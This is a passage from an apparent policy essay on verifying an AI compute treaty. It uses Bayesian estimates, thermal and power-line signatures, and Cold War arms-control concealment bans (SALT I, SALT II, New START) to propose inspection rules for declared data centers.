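The reason is that a command bunker would look much the same. An analyst can update an estimate with Bayes' rule:

Odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with a data center ÷ chance without one)

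Suppose the analyst starts with a 1 percent chance that the complex holds a large data center, or odds of 1 to 99. Guards and excavation are about equally likely whether or not it does, so seeing them leaves the estimate at about 1 percent. Evidence that was 20 times as likely with a data center as without one would change the odds to 20 to 99, or about 17 percent. That might justify asking for a visit, though the complex would still probably not hold a large data center.

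Heat in the lake could be evidence of that kind. Open water loses very roughly 40 more watts per square meter for each degree it warms. A one-square-kilometer lake that took all the heat from a 1-gigawatt site would therefore become about 25 °C warmer. It would not freeze in a Beijing winter, and the difference would be obvious across about a hundred of Landsat's thermal pixels. At 100 MW the lake would warm by 2.5 °C, which an analyst could more easily mistake for natural variation. A lake of that size could therefore help hide a medium-sized data center but would expose the "massive" one Webster has in mind, unless most of the heat went elsewhere.

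New high-voltage lines would also help distinguish a data center from a command center, which needs far less than a gigawatt of power. Webster adds that a Chinese government running a secret program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it isn't a reason to believe the program exists, because it would apply equally to every closed site in China. If analysts looked for a warm lake and large power lines and found neither, they should lower their estimate, though not to zero.

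Inspection would be the normal way to find out whether a bunker contains AI chips, but few governments would let foreigners into a wartime command bunker, so a refusal would be little evidence of hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because this could make verification much harder. An agreement could turn that advice into a rule, but it would still need some way to check that a bunker had no AI chips in it.

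### Treaty bans on deliberate concealment

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missiles, and agreed not to hide them from each other's satellites. Their treaties refer to these satellites and other remote sensors as "national technical means." SALT I, the set of agreements they signed in 1972, contained two separate promises. Neither side would interfere with the other's sensors, for example by blinding a satellite, and neither would use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Later treaties kept both promises but changed the details:

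| Agreement | What it banned | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | "Deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification | Existing construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices |
| SALT II, Article XV (signed 1979, never ratified) | The same, including shelters over missile silos and encrypted test signals where they impede verification | The same practices, and tests of devices that help missiles get past defenses |
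| New START, Article X (2011 to February 2026) | "Concealment measures" that impede verification, including at test ranges | Cover or concealment at bases for land-based missiles, and "environmental shelters" for weapons |

The bans were meant to stop either side from adding new cover to defeat the other's satellites. They still allowed some existing practices, so shipyards that had already been building submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

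A dispute over SALT I shows that this distinction was hard to apply. From 1973, American crews put large prefabricated shelters over Minuteman missile silos while strengthening the silos. The Soviet Union complained to the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries discussed compliance, that this could be deliberate concealment. The United States answered that the shelters protected the work from the weather. Without admitting a violation, it reduced their size by almost half in 1977, as the State Department told Congress the following year.

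Both sides had a point, since the shelters had a practical use and also blocked the view. The commission didn't have to decide what the Americans intended, because a smaller shelter could keep the rain off and leave more of the silo visible. SALT II then banned silo shelters that impeded verification, whatever their purpose. The dispute was also easier to settle because the shelters, unlike a roof over a data center's chillers, were temporary, and Soviet satellites could photograph the silos again once the shelters were gone.

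Wasil and colleagues suggest that commitments to non-interference and data exchange, like those in the START treaties, could make satellites more useful for checking an AI agreement.

### Applying the rule to commercial buildings

A ban copied from SALT I would be weak against data centers because much of their equipment is already indoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually housed inside, and some owners also enclose substations and transformers for reasons such as heat, noise and security. All of this would be exempt as existing practice, so a state that wanted to hide a site's capacity could copy a commercial design and give the commercial reason for it.

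The word "deliberate" would also make violations hard to prove, because the evidence of an owner's intent would be in private emails and design files. New START left the word out, so only the effect of the concealment mattered. But applied literally to data centers, that wording would forbid every indoor chiller room, and the exceptions needed to make it workable would also permit disguised sites.

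The concealment ban would do even less about a secret data center that looks like a factory. An undeclared site would already violate the agreement, and the prospect of a second violation would not deter a state willing to commit the first. A treaty also could not reasonably restrict the roofs of all factories. The ban would help mainly when something changed in plain view, such as netting appearing over a known substation. The other side could then object to the netting without first proving what was under it.

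A narrower rule for declared sites would be more practical. Like SALT II's rule on silos, it could name specific equipment and apply regardless of motive. For instance, owners of sites above 10 MW might have to give notice before covering any outdoor cooling equipment or substation. If the equipment was indoors from the start, they could provide drawings and admit inspectors during construction. Baker and colleagues describe a similar IAEA practice, in which inspectors check a plant's design on site for hidden rooms or pipes.

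On such a visit, an inspector could assess a site's capacity without entering the server halls, which hold what the owner most wants to protect. A 200 MW cooling plant may have only 10 to 14 large water-cooled chillers, and the inspector could count them and read their rating plates. The number of sites would also be manageable. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is comparable to the 1,000 Minuteman silos the United States had under SALT I. However, private companies own most of the data centers and would have to accept the visits.

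New START could allow cover at missile bases partly because each side had the right to as many as 18 on-site inspections a year. SALT I provided for none, so if one side covered a silo, the other had no other way to check it. An AI agreement could follow New START by letting owners keep their equipment indoors if inspectors could choose a certain number of buildings to enter each year. To check suspected factories, inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared buildings.
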